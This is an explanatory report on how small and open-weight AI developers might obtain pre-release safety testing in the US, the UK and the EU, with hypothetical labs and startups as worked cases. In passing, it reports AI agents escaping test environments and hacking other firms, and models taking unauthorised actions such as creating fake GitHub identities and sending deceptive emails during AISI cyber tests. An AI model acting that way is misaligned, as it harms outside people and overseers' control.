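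None of this is a safety test of a member's model. NIST asks members to contribute models for the group's research, but it doesn't promise to use everything they offer. A developer might learn how to design a better test, or meet people from CAISI who could arrange one, but it could still release its model without any government testing.

NIST asks applicants to leave proprietary information out of the letter and will not treat anything in it as confidential. A developer that has found an alarming ability in an unreleased model should therefore save the details for a more protected conversation.

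### The AI Technology Evaluation

Of the four routes, only the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) lets any developer submit a model under published terms. A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched it in July 2026. According to the AITE road map (NIST, 2026), participation is open to everyone who can abide by the participation agreement and the rules. Developers apply by email, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

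If a public benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have seen them in training, and a high score may show only that it has memorised them. To avoid this, NIST's programme keeps its test data in a closed environment that developers can't access. Some participants supply models, and others supply private datasets with a task to perform on them. Model providers learn how their systems compare with others on the same data.

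The NIST (2026) announcement lists three initial tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. All three use vision language models, which take in both images and text, to analyse images. The scores measure how accurate a model is at that work, not whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or how easily a user could remove its safeguards.

Places are also scarce. The programme launched with results from a single model, and its evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST plans to accept only a "very limited number" of further models in the first of four phases, a small number in the second, and a large number only in the third. It has given no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and interest.

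AITE could in principle expand into safety testing, though NIST has announced no plans for this. NIST eventually wants AITE to have hundreds of tests and be secure enough to hold sensitive but unclassified government data. It also says it intends to evaluate academic and open-source models, which CAISI has never said about its pre-release work. But NIST publishes each model's name and scores on a leaderboard. While this suits a contest in reading medical or scientific images, publishing scores for dangerous abilities would show people with bad intentions which model to download.

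### A university lab with a biology model

Suppose a university lab has trained a model that proposes new proteins, and plans to publish the weights with a paper in ten weeks. The researchers built it to find medicines. One of them worries that it might also help someone design a toxin, and nobody in the group knows how to check this safely.

The lab writes to CAISI first. Biosecurity is one of the centre's stated priorities, and the projects on its interest page include the evaluation of "biomolecular prediction and design", which is what the lab's model does. The model fits that description better than many of the chatbots that CAISI tests for large companies. There is no application form, so the lab sends a short message with the release date and an offer to share the weights. It may get a full test, an invitation to do joint research, a polite refusal or no answer. CAISI has not publicly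 indicated which is most likely, or whether ten weeks is long enough.

The lab next considers Executive Order 14409, which lets it ask whether its model is covered. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, which a protein model lacks, and the reported exemption for open models would also exclude it. Confirmation that the model isn't covered would give the researchers no information about toxins. The order doesn't require permission to publish, so they can skip this step without breaking any rule.

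The consortium looks more useful. The lab has expertise to offer the task group on chemical and biological security, and its university has lawyers who can read the CRADA. The lab sends a letter that describes its skills and leaves out the worrying details of the model. If NIST keeps to two reviews a year, its answer could easily come after the paper is out. Membership might help the lab assess its next model, but it won't settle whether the lab should release this one.

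AITE has a genomics task, but it doesn't suit the researchers' model, which takes in protein sequences, because NIST supplies images to analyse. They could instead offer NIST a private dataset and learn how leading models perform on it, but their own model would remain untested.

The lab would do best to write to CAISI and send the consortium letter at the same time, as early as it can and ideally months before the paper is ready. If CAISI hasn't replied by the tenth week, the researchers will have to choose between publishing the weights untested and holding them back without knowing for how long.

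## Can a small developer get a test from the UK institute?

A small developer can ask AISI to test an unreleased model, but AISI doesn't appear to have published a way to apply. It chooses which models to test, and has mostly chosen the strongest general-purpose ones. Universities and non-profits have usually reached AISI through joint research and grants. A developer can learn a lot about making a model safer this way, but it doesn't get an assessment of its own model before release.

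### How AISI chooses models

In February 2024, three months after it opened, AISI set out its criteria for choosing which models to test. It wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful abilities, based partly on how much computing power was used to train them and how accessible they would be.

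For an open-weight model from a small group, these two factors conflict. The group will have trained it with much less computing power than a large company would use, which suggests a weaker model. But anyone will be able to download it, which makes it highly accessible. AISI said it would consider openly released systems, but did not explain how it weighs one factor against the other.

The 2024 criteria also allow for some specialised models, because AISI's definition of advanced AI included "highly capable narrow AI models" that could cause harm in a particular field. The university lab with the protein model could fairly argue that its model fits this description.

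In practice, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was selective. It said in October 2024 that in its first year it wanted to test the systems that would teach it most about the frontier and how it was developing. It focused that year on the strongest general-purpose systems, which would leave out a protein model however risky it was. But AISI chose its risk areas partly by looking for subjects where government has special expertise and others were not already doing the work. Biological weapons are one such subject, so a biology lab may have a better case than a startup with an ordinary chatbot.

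In both 2024 documents, AISI said it wanted a better way to identify risky models than computing power alone. As of late October 2026, its blog had no post devoted to such a method. The 2024 criteria are therefore the most recent detailed ones on record, but AISI may no longer follow them closely.

AISI may also test a small developer's model without being asked. It periodically ran its automated tests on sets of publicly available models to get a baseline for judging new systems. Those sets could include a small developer's open-weight model, but only after its release, and the developer might never hear about the test.

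### Asking for a test

In its current account of its work, the AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before release and collaborates with top AI companies. It neither invites nor excludes submissions from other developers, and the account includes no application form, minimum size, capability threshold or waiting time. Large companies presumably deal directly with institute staff they already know, whereas a small developer would have to write to strangers.

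A letter to AISI would probably do best if it named a specific danger, offered the weights and gave a release date some months away. Asking AISI to certify the model as safe would be a mistake. The developer can't simply run AISI's tests itself, because AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. It can at least use Inspect, which is free testing software. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* offered it to startups and academics, among others.

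A small developer would also be competing for testers with AISI's work on very large risks. On 29 November 2026, AISI told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, in a session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The risk AISI described comes from a few companies at the frontier, so AISI seems unlikely to free up testers for anyone else.

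### Research with open-model groups

AISI's best-documented work with a group that builds open models is its 2025 study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Language models learn from web text, some of which covers subjects such as hacking and biological threats. The researchers found that removing harmful material before training protected a model from tampering far better than adding defences afterwards.

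This was useful to other developers partly because large companies had published little about filtering. The AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into it, but that the public did not know their current methods or how well they worked. Anthropic had reported a finding similar to AISI's. EleutherAI works in the open, so it is a natural partner for research that AISI wants to publish.

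Filtering web-scale data is expensive for a small group, and a filter's mistakes can leave harmful text in or lower the quality of what remains. Even so, AISI's safeguards researchers judged filtering and audits with full access to the model to be the two most important techniques for open-weight models. They also wrote a checklist of questions that a small group can use, without AISI's help, to summarise how it manages the risks of an open release.

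The study with EleutherAI resembles a pre-release test in that researchers try to measure what someone could do with a model after tampering with it. But the researchers were testing whether a method works in general, and they published their results. In a pre-release test, AISI would examine one model early enough for the developer to change its plans. EleutherAI was also a partner in the research, so the study was not an independent check on EleutherAI's models.

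In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of filtering in open-weight protein models, the kind that the university lab wants to release. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. "Selective" presumably means that it weakened dangerous abilities while preserving most of the useful ones.

That result is less encouraging than the one for language models. If the lab filtered its data, the model would probably be safer at release, but someone with the weights might be able to train the missing ability back in. This may be because an attacker can collect the public protein data that the developer left out, though this is a guess. The lab would still have good reason to want its model tested, and the test would need to include fine-tuning.

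On the same day, AISI published another study, which tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information and considered what this means for controlling access to such tools. The lab's fallback plan is to publish the paper and keep the weights private. If an agent can recreate the model from the paper, withholding the weights will protect the public less than the lab might hope.

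Both studies show that by late 2026 AISI was interested in specialised biology models, which its focus in 2024 would have left out, although neither study was a pre-release test for a university. The lab might therefore get further by proposing a joint experiment than by asking for a test. For example, it could offer AISI a filtered and an unfiltered version of its model, and AISI's chemical and biological team could try to restore the filtered version's missing abilities. This would come close to the test the lab wanted, if the lab waited for the result before publishing the weights.

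### Grants and other partnerships

AISI also funds outside researchers. In October 2024 it invited people from academia, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 to work on systemic AI safety, which deals with AI's effects on society as a whole. The following month it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to behave as intended, announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million.

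AISI presented all of these as support for research, not as a way to get a model tested. A university could still use a grant to design a test for biological risks and try it on its own model, but it would have to apply early. AISI announced the 20 recipients of its systemic safety grants in April 2025, almost six months after it opened the call. At that speed, a lab ten weeks from publication would hear back long after its paper was out.

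For startups, the closest thing to a precedent may be AISI's partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. They announced it in February 2026 as a way to explore the security and social effects of voice AI. ElevenLabs does not compete to build the best general-purpose model, so AISI is evidently willing to work with a company whose product raises a distinct risk. However, ElevenLabs is much bigger than a typical startup, and AISI did not describe the partnership as pre-release testing.

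### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI can't be sure of getting even the models it most wants to test. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release tests of its models.

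On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked that American agencies test new models first. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to be complying, and OpenAI declined to comment.

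The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) linked the request to White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. The concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding security flaws, since it could leak from any organisation with early access. But AISI also works with Britain's cyber defenders, who need time to prepare too. After release, AISI could presumably still have tested the public versions as an ordinary customer, but without the special access that makes its tests thorough.

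The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) supports that account, announcing on 12 October that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models. If they were the ones released on 22 September, they had been out for almost three weeks, and AISI had missed its chance to test them before release.

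The policy did not directly affect most small developers. An American official described it as applying to every new frontier model from an American company. A startup in London should therefore be able to approach AISI without involving the US government, and so should an American university with a modest model. An American startup close to the frontier, such as Reflection AI, might find it harder.

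Still, the dispute shows how much the voluntary system depends on bargaining. Neither AISI nor a developer can force the other to take part. A large company has some influence because AISI wants to test its next model. A small developer has little to offer AISI beyond an interesting research question.

### Should testing become a legal duty?

The dispute intensified a British debate about whether developers should be legally required to let the government test their models. In a speech on 12 October, the same day as the Cabinet Office announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to compulsory testing (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

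The specific plans announced that day were narrower, and none would require a developer to submit a model before release. Ministers said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI systems that escape human control. They also promised to support AI verification, which means checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems.

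In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, the absence of proof of safety before release, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

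That last gap matters most to open-weight developers. The committee was particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A rule about irreversible release could also cover a British university that posts its weights online, unless Parliament exempted it. None of the ten gaps is specifically about a developer that wants a government test and can't get one, though such a developer might benefit if independent verification became easier to find.

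A British law would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms, which are outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could try to cover any model available in Britain, but such a law would be hard to enforce against a foreign group that publishes its weights online. Developers based in Britain would be the easiest to regulate, and many of them are small.

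Burnham discussed the subject with MPs on 30 November. His four principles were human control at every level, openness about risks, independent verification and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs to verify models, which would suit a company with hundreds of staff better than a volunteer project with no office. He also spoke of concentrating models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with open weights. He called the principles the start of a conversation and did not mention open-weight developers when he set them out.

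*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents Prime Minister Burnham's statement mainly as a call for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Burnham planned to pursue this agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The principles do not require developers to submit models for testing.

If Parliament created such a duty, it would probably set a threshold, because AISI could not test every model. Narayan warned about this in his speech, recalling that Britain's first factory inspectorate, created in 1833, had four inspectors for thousands of mills. A developer below the threshold could still release its model without a test, as it can now, but it would have no right to one. It might even find a test harder to get, because AISI would have to test the models covered by the law first.

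A lot would depend on what the threshold measured. If it measured computing power, nearly all small developers would fall below it, including the university lab with its protein model. A threshold based on dangerous abilities or irreversible release could make the law apply to the lab. The lab would then get the test it wanted, though it might have to delay its paper and pay for staff to help the testers. A volunteer project in the same position might give up on releasing its model. Parliament could avoid some of this by letting developers below the threshold request a test and by funding AISI to carry it out, but neither Narayan's October plans nor Burnham's principles include this.

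## What does EU law offer a small model developer?

The European Union already has the kind of threshold that Britain is debating. A company whose general-purpose model is above the threshold must test it for serious risks before release, and must usually bring in outside testers too. Developers below the threshold don't have to do this, but they also have no right to a government test. Most EU support for small firms is for testing finished products, which does little to help a group find out whether its model's weights are dangerous.

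### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The main rule is in Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs (European Commission, *Article 51*, online edition of the AI Act). The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change this threshold.

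Developers can estimate a model's training compute, in floating-point operations, by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens (the word fragments it reads) and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twentieth of the 10²⁵ threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 at 40% of its top speed, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Nearly all university labs and volunteer projects will stay below that, but a well-funded startup might not.

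The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include the model's test results, its number of users and its access to tools, according to the European Commission. A small model with a worrying ability could therefore end up with the same duties as a much larger one. The Commission may also change the threshold as technology develops.

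A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out this procedure. A team that has booked the chips for a very large training run presumably already knows it will pass the threshold, so it may have to give notice months before there is a finished model to test. In its notice, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer has not notified it. After any designation, the developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

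### Open weights and university research

A lower compute figure helps decide whether the rules for general-purpose models apply at all. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Developers who release such a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the duties, mainly the technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must follow the testing rules even if they publish the weights.

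Universities also have a research exemption, but it may end as soon as they publish a model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's recitals list direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. A university could argue that the Act defines market supply as part of a commercial activity, even when the product is free, and that it separately excludes models built solely for scientific research. It's unclear whether that argument would succeed if companies then started using the model. A cautious university would assume that the rules apply to any large language model it posts.

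The research exemption is also part of a dispute over much bigger companies. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other firms, and the AI Office asked both companies for explanations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, the Office's powers may be weakest before release, when a test would be most useful. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

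The university lab with the protein model probably falls outside these rules. Its model generates protein sequences rather than language, so by the Commission's indicator it isn't a general-purpose model. The lab can publish without notifying the AI Office, but the Office also has no power under Article 92 to test whether the model can design toxins.

### When the AI Office tests a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, the deadline and the possible fines. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

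Christoph describes the Office's powers as a sequence that begins with requests for documents, so most developers would be asked for documents long before anyone tested their models. The European Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The notice also says the Office has built the structures and skills it needs for enforcement, but gives no staff numbers.

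A developer could still ask the AI Office for a test, but no procedure exists for this. The European Commission's list of documents that providers should submit to the Office includes notifications, incident reports and requests to reconsider a designation, but not requests for testing.

The EU's best-documented early access went to a different body, its cybersecurity agency ENISA. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by 10 September 2026. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the talks took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The public still couldn't use Mythos 5, but Anthropic had released it to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's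 most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA's work on Mythos 5 therefore hardly counts as pre-release testing.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading labs. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but thinks it is not enough, because the companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible. Small developers might find it a useful guide to decisions they have to make alone, though she proposes it as a tool for supervising the large labs.

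### Who does the testing for the Office

The Office is paying outside specialists to build its tests. Its tender was worth €9,080,000 in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular risks, and the sixth is for software to run evaluations. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the value of three of them:

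| Lot | Value | Known winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not found |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | Not found |
| Harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks and evaluation software | About €3.5 million for the three lots together | Technopolis Group for sociotechnical risks |

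FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which develops biological threat evaluations. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), so the American and European tests for biological risks may have a lot in common. The consultancy Technopolis Group describes its job as developing risk models and evaluations to support enforcement of the Act (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

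All this work is for the regulator. If the Office published some of the benchmarks, a small lab could run them itself, though the biological ones will probably stay secret. The lab would probably do better to try to hire a contractor directly, but the contractor might then have a conflict of interest if the Office asked it to assess the same model.

### What a developer must test for itself

Most developers of models with systemic risk have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign must show compliance by other means. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to a "small number" of providers, according to the European Commission.

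Before release, a signatory must assess four risks in particular: help with CBRN weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and must not release the model if the assessed risk exceeds that limit. Its testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and enough computing power. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks.

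Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a developer must show that its model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, and that nothing else suggests more risk.

The reference model can be another company's, but only if the developer has its weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. A thoroughly documented open model might qualify. The reference model must also have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full process since then. A startup spending millions on a new model in 2026 presumably hopes to outperform most models from before July 2025, so this exception may not help it much.

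The other exception is for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and they must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. This could help a startup if no evaluator has time to test its model. It's less clear whether the exception covers a startup that found an evaluator but couldn't afford the fee.

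The Code also makes a weak promise to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). They "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources" for external evaluation, but the Code doesn't specify how much support, what kind or how soon. It extends the same offer to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. The EU usually defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, so a startup with valuable shares and little revenue could qualify.

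The firmer concessions concern paperwork and management. An SME still has to do the tests, but it can give less detail in its Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office, and can put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee.

A government institute might be able to serve as the external evaluator. The Code requires evaluators to have expertise and information security, and to promise to protect confidential information. A body like the UK's AISI should meet all three requirements. A startup that managed to get a test from AISI might then be able to use the result in the EU.

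Most leading organisations that evaluate AI models before release are based outside Europe, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission plans to propose criteria for third-party evaluators and to fund a new EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operating in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new capacity looks like the EU plan most likely to give small developers a real test. However, it is meant to help providers comply with the Act and the Code, so firms below the threshold may not be eligible.

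### Support for small firms

Several EU schemes have names that suggest they might test a model. Only the planned evaluation capacity is designed to look for dangerous abilities.

| Scheme | What it tests | Cost to a small firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | AI systems under development | Normally free | Varies by country |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Products for healthcare, manufacturing, farming and cities | Subsidised | Launched in 2023 |
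| Union testing facilities | Systems already on sale, for regulators | Not a service for firms | Pilot call in 2024 |
| Cybersecurity testing platform | AI used for cyber defence | Participants pay their own costs | Planned for late 2026 |
| EU evaluation capacity | Models' abilities and safeguards | Not announced | Planned for 2027 |

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, supervised by a national authority that advises it on the law. The Act gives SMEs based in the EU priority access, though authorities may charge them for exceptional costs. Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but a firm should check with its own authority before planning to use one. A startup that sells a medical chatbot could learn a lot about its legal duties in a sandbox, but the Act doesn't require the authority to have biologists or hackers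 who could probe the underlying model.

The Testing and Experimentation Facilities let a company check whether a product works in realistic conditions, such as a farm robot in a field or a diagnostic tool in a hospital setting. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist requires different experts.

Union testing facilities are for the authorities that police the market. According to the European Commission's call for a pilot, they help national authorities check systems after sale and give advice when those authorities or the AI Board ask for it.

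ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are building the cybersecurity platform so that hospitals, power companies and others can see how well AI protects their networks. Participants arrange their own access to a model. The Commission says the platform is not for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the Act.

### Two startups plan an open release

Suppose two startups in Lyon each plan to publish the weights of a language model in September. The smaller startup has trained the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The larger one plans to train a 150-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold.

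The smaller startup has few legal obligations. It chooses an open-source licence, writes its copyright policy, summarises its training data and uploads the weights. It doesn't have to notify the Commission, hire an evaluator or write a Model Report.

Suppose an engineer at a startup notices that its model, which is not classed as having systemic risk, is unusually good at answering questions about pathogens. The Code of Practice promises help for SMEs in its safety chapter, but that chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The startup could still ask the AI Office for help. If its warning were convincing, however, the Office might consider designating the model as having systemic risk, which would impose more duties on the startup. A founder with a launch date might well decide not to write, so the rules give developers who notice a problem a reason not to raise it.

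The larger startup has to begin much earlier. When it books chips in January for a training run that will end in June, it knows it will pass the threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it signs the Code, it has four more weeks to confirm its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage risk.

The startup should look for evaluators while the model is still training. A public call takes four weeks, and the tests take about four more once the model is ready. If the startup waits until the end of June, nine weeks before its release, it will have only about a week to fix whatever the evaluators find, even if it signs a contract the day the call closes.

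Releasing a model's weights openly makes the Code's safeguard requirement harder for a startup to meet. The Code requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer will distribute the model. Refusal training is too easy to undo to meet that standard. The startup would have to either show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, perhaps because the startup filtered the training data, or offer the model through an API first and withhold the weights. The Code lists this kind of staged release as one possible safeguard.

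The Code normally requires the startup to strongly protect its model's weights against theft until it publishes them, but exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The Model Report is due by the release date, although the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the startup is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

A real European project may soon have to follow a similar timetable. The Commission has chosen a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages, as Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* reports. The competition called for more than 400 billion parameters. If the model uses 400 billion parameters for every token, its training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, and the consortium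 will need to notify the Commission and arrange its tests before it publishes the weights.

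## What must a developer supply and accept?

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice can read in advance what testing will require. Developers who approach the American or British institute mostly can't, because the testing agreements are largely unpublished. The available information comes from official announcements, the text of Executive Order 14409, leaks about the framework that implements it, and a list of documents that the US government refuses to release.

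The government produced that list because the Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

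Participating companies don't seem to have a copy either. The White House sent them a draft and received their edits, but Mitchell reported in September that the White House let nobody scan or photograph the final version. The seven-page document has little room for detail, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) refers to security terms that the government and each company agree on, so a developer should probably expect to negotiate.

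### What the testers receive

The executive order lets developers give the government "access" to a model but doesn't specify whether that means an API or the weights. Mitchell's sources said that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If she is right, a large company could keep working with its other models during the review, but a small lab may have only one model, and its researchers may need it to finish their paper.

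Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. That makes the test more realistic, since an early version may behave quite differently, but a small developer could then learn of a serious problem only after spending its training budget.

Testers often also want a version of the model with fewer safeguards and details of the safeguards themselves, as NIST and the AI Security Institute did in their work with the large companies. An open-weight lab can probably supply a version without safeguards easily, because it may have kept a copy from before refusal training.

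Such a model can do damage during testing. Nolan reports that in AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. It afterwards began building new network controls and monitoring. No published terms specify who would compensate a victim. A compensation claim small enough for Anthropic to absorb might still bankrupt a startup, so a small developer should raise liability before it hands anything over.

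### Classified testing and other agencies

CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. It is unclear from NIST's announcement whether a developer can refuse a particular agency. The developer gains testers with classified knowledge, but without security clearances its own staff may not be allowed to see the findings they would need to fix the model. This restriction would be especially awkward for university groups with many foreign researchers.

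The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a foreign developer that gives a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security concerns in its home country. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Given the autumn dispute over AISI's access, an American startup that hopes for tests in both the United States and Britain should first ask whether the framework allows this.

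### Secrets and costs

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't define any of them. Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the details before opting in. A sensible developer would ask whether officials may keep the weights after the test, who else may see them, and whether the government may reuse anything it learns. An open-weight lab will publish its weights anyway, so it has more reason to protect its unpublished methods and private training data than the weights.

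Companies in the American process have apparently supplied confidential customer lists as well as models. The government drew its trusted partners from those lists, and 28 of the 30 withheld records are messages telling AI labs which partners may have early access to a model. A project that gives its weights away has no such list. The government is withholding the messages under the exemption for confidential commercial information, which offers developers some reassurance about secrecy, but Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether it may do so.

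Neither the order nor NIST's announcement specifies who pays for a test. The order's text in the Federal Register assigns only the cost of its own publication, which the Department of War pays. There is no sign that CAISI charges a fee. Each side most likely pays for its own staff and computers, though this is an inference.

### The 30-day window

Under the order, the government can have access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which is misleading because the partners get the model before the public does, and the order doesn't specify how long that stage lasts. The public might therefore get the model well over 30 days after the government does. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

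OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished, but the launch suggests how the partner stage might work. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners on 26 June 2026. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

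This sequence works for a hosted model because the company controls who can log in, but it fits open weights badly. The partner stage is supposed to give defenders time to strengthen critical infrastructure before others get the model. An ordinary open release gives them no head start, because a hospital's security team and a criminal can download the weights at the same time. The lab could first send the weights privately to a few partners, but each would need the hardware to run them, and any partner could leak them.

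A developer could restore a partner stage by hosting the model before releasing its weights. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, although its hosted service was open to the public. A small lab would have to pay for the hosting, and a community project that posts every intermediate version would have to change how it works.

The question is mostly theoretical for now because the framework reportedly excludes open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: the administration may want more American open models, and a safety review may seem pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards after downloading the model. The second reason applies only to tests of refusals, since testers can also measure what the model does when it doesn't refuse.

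### Who counts as a trusted partner

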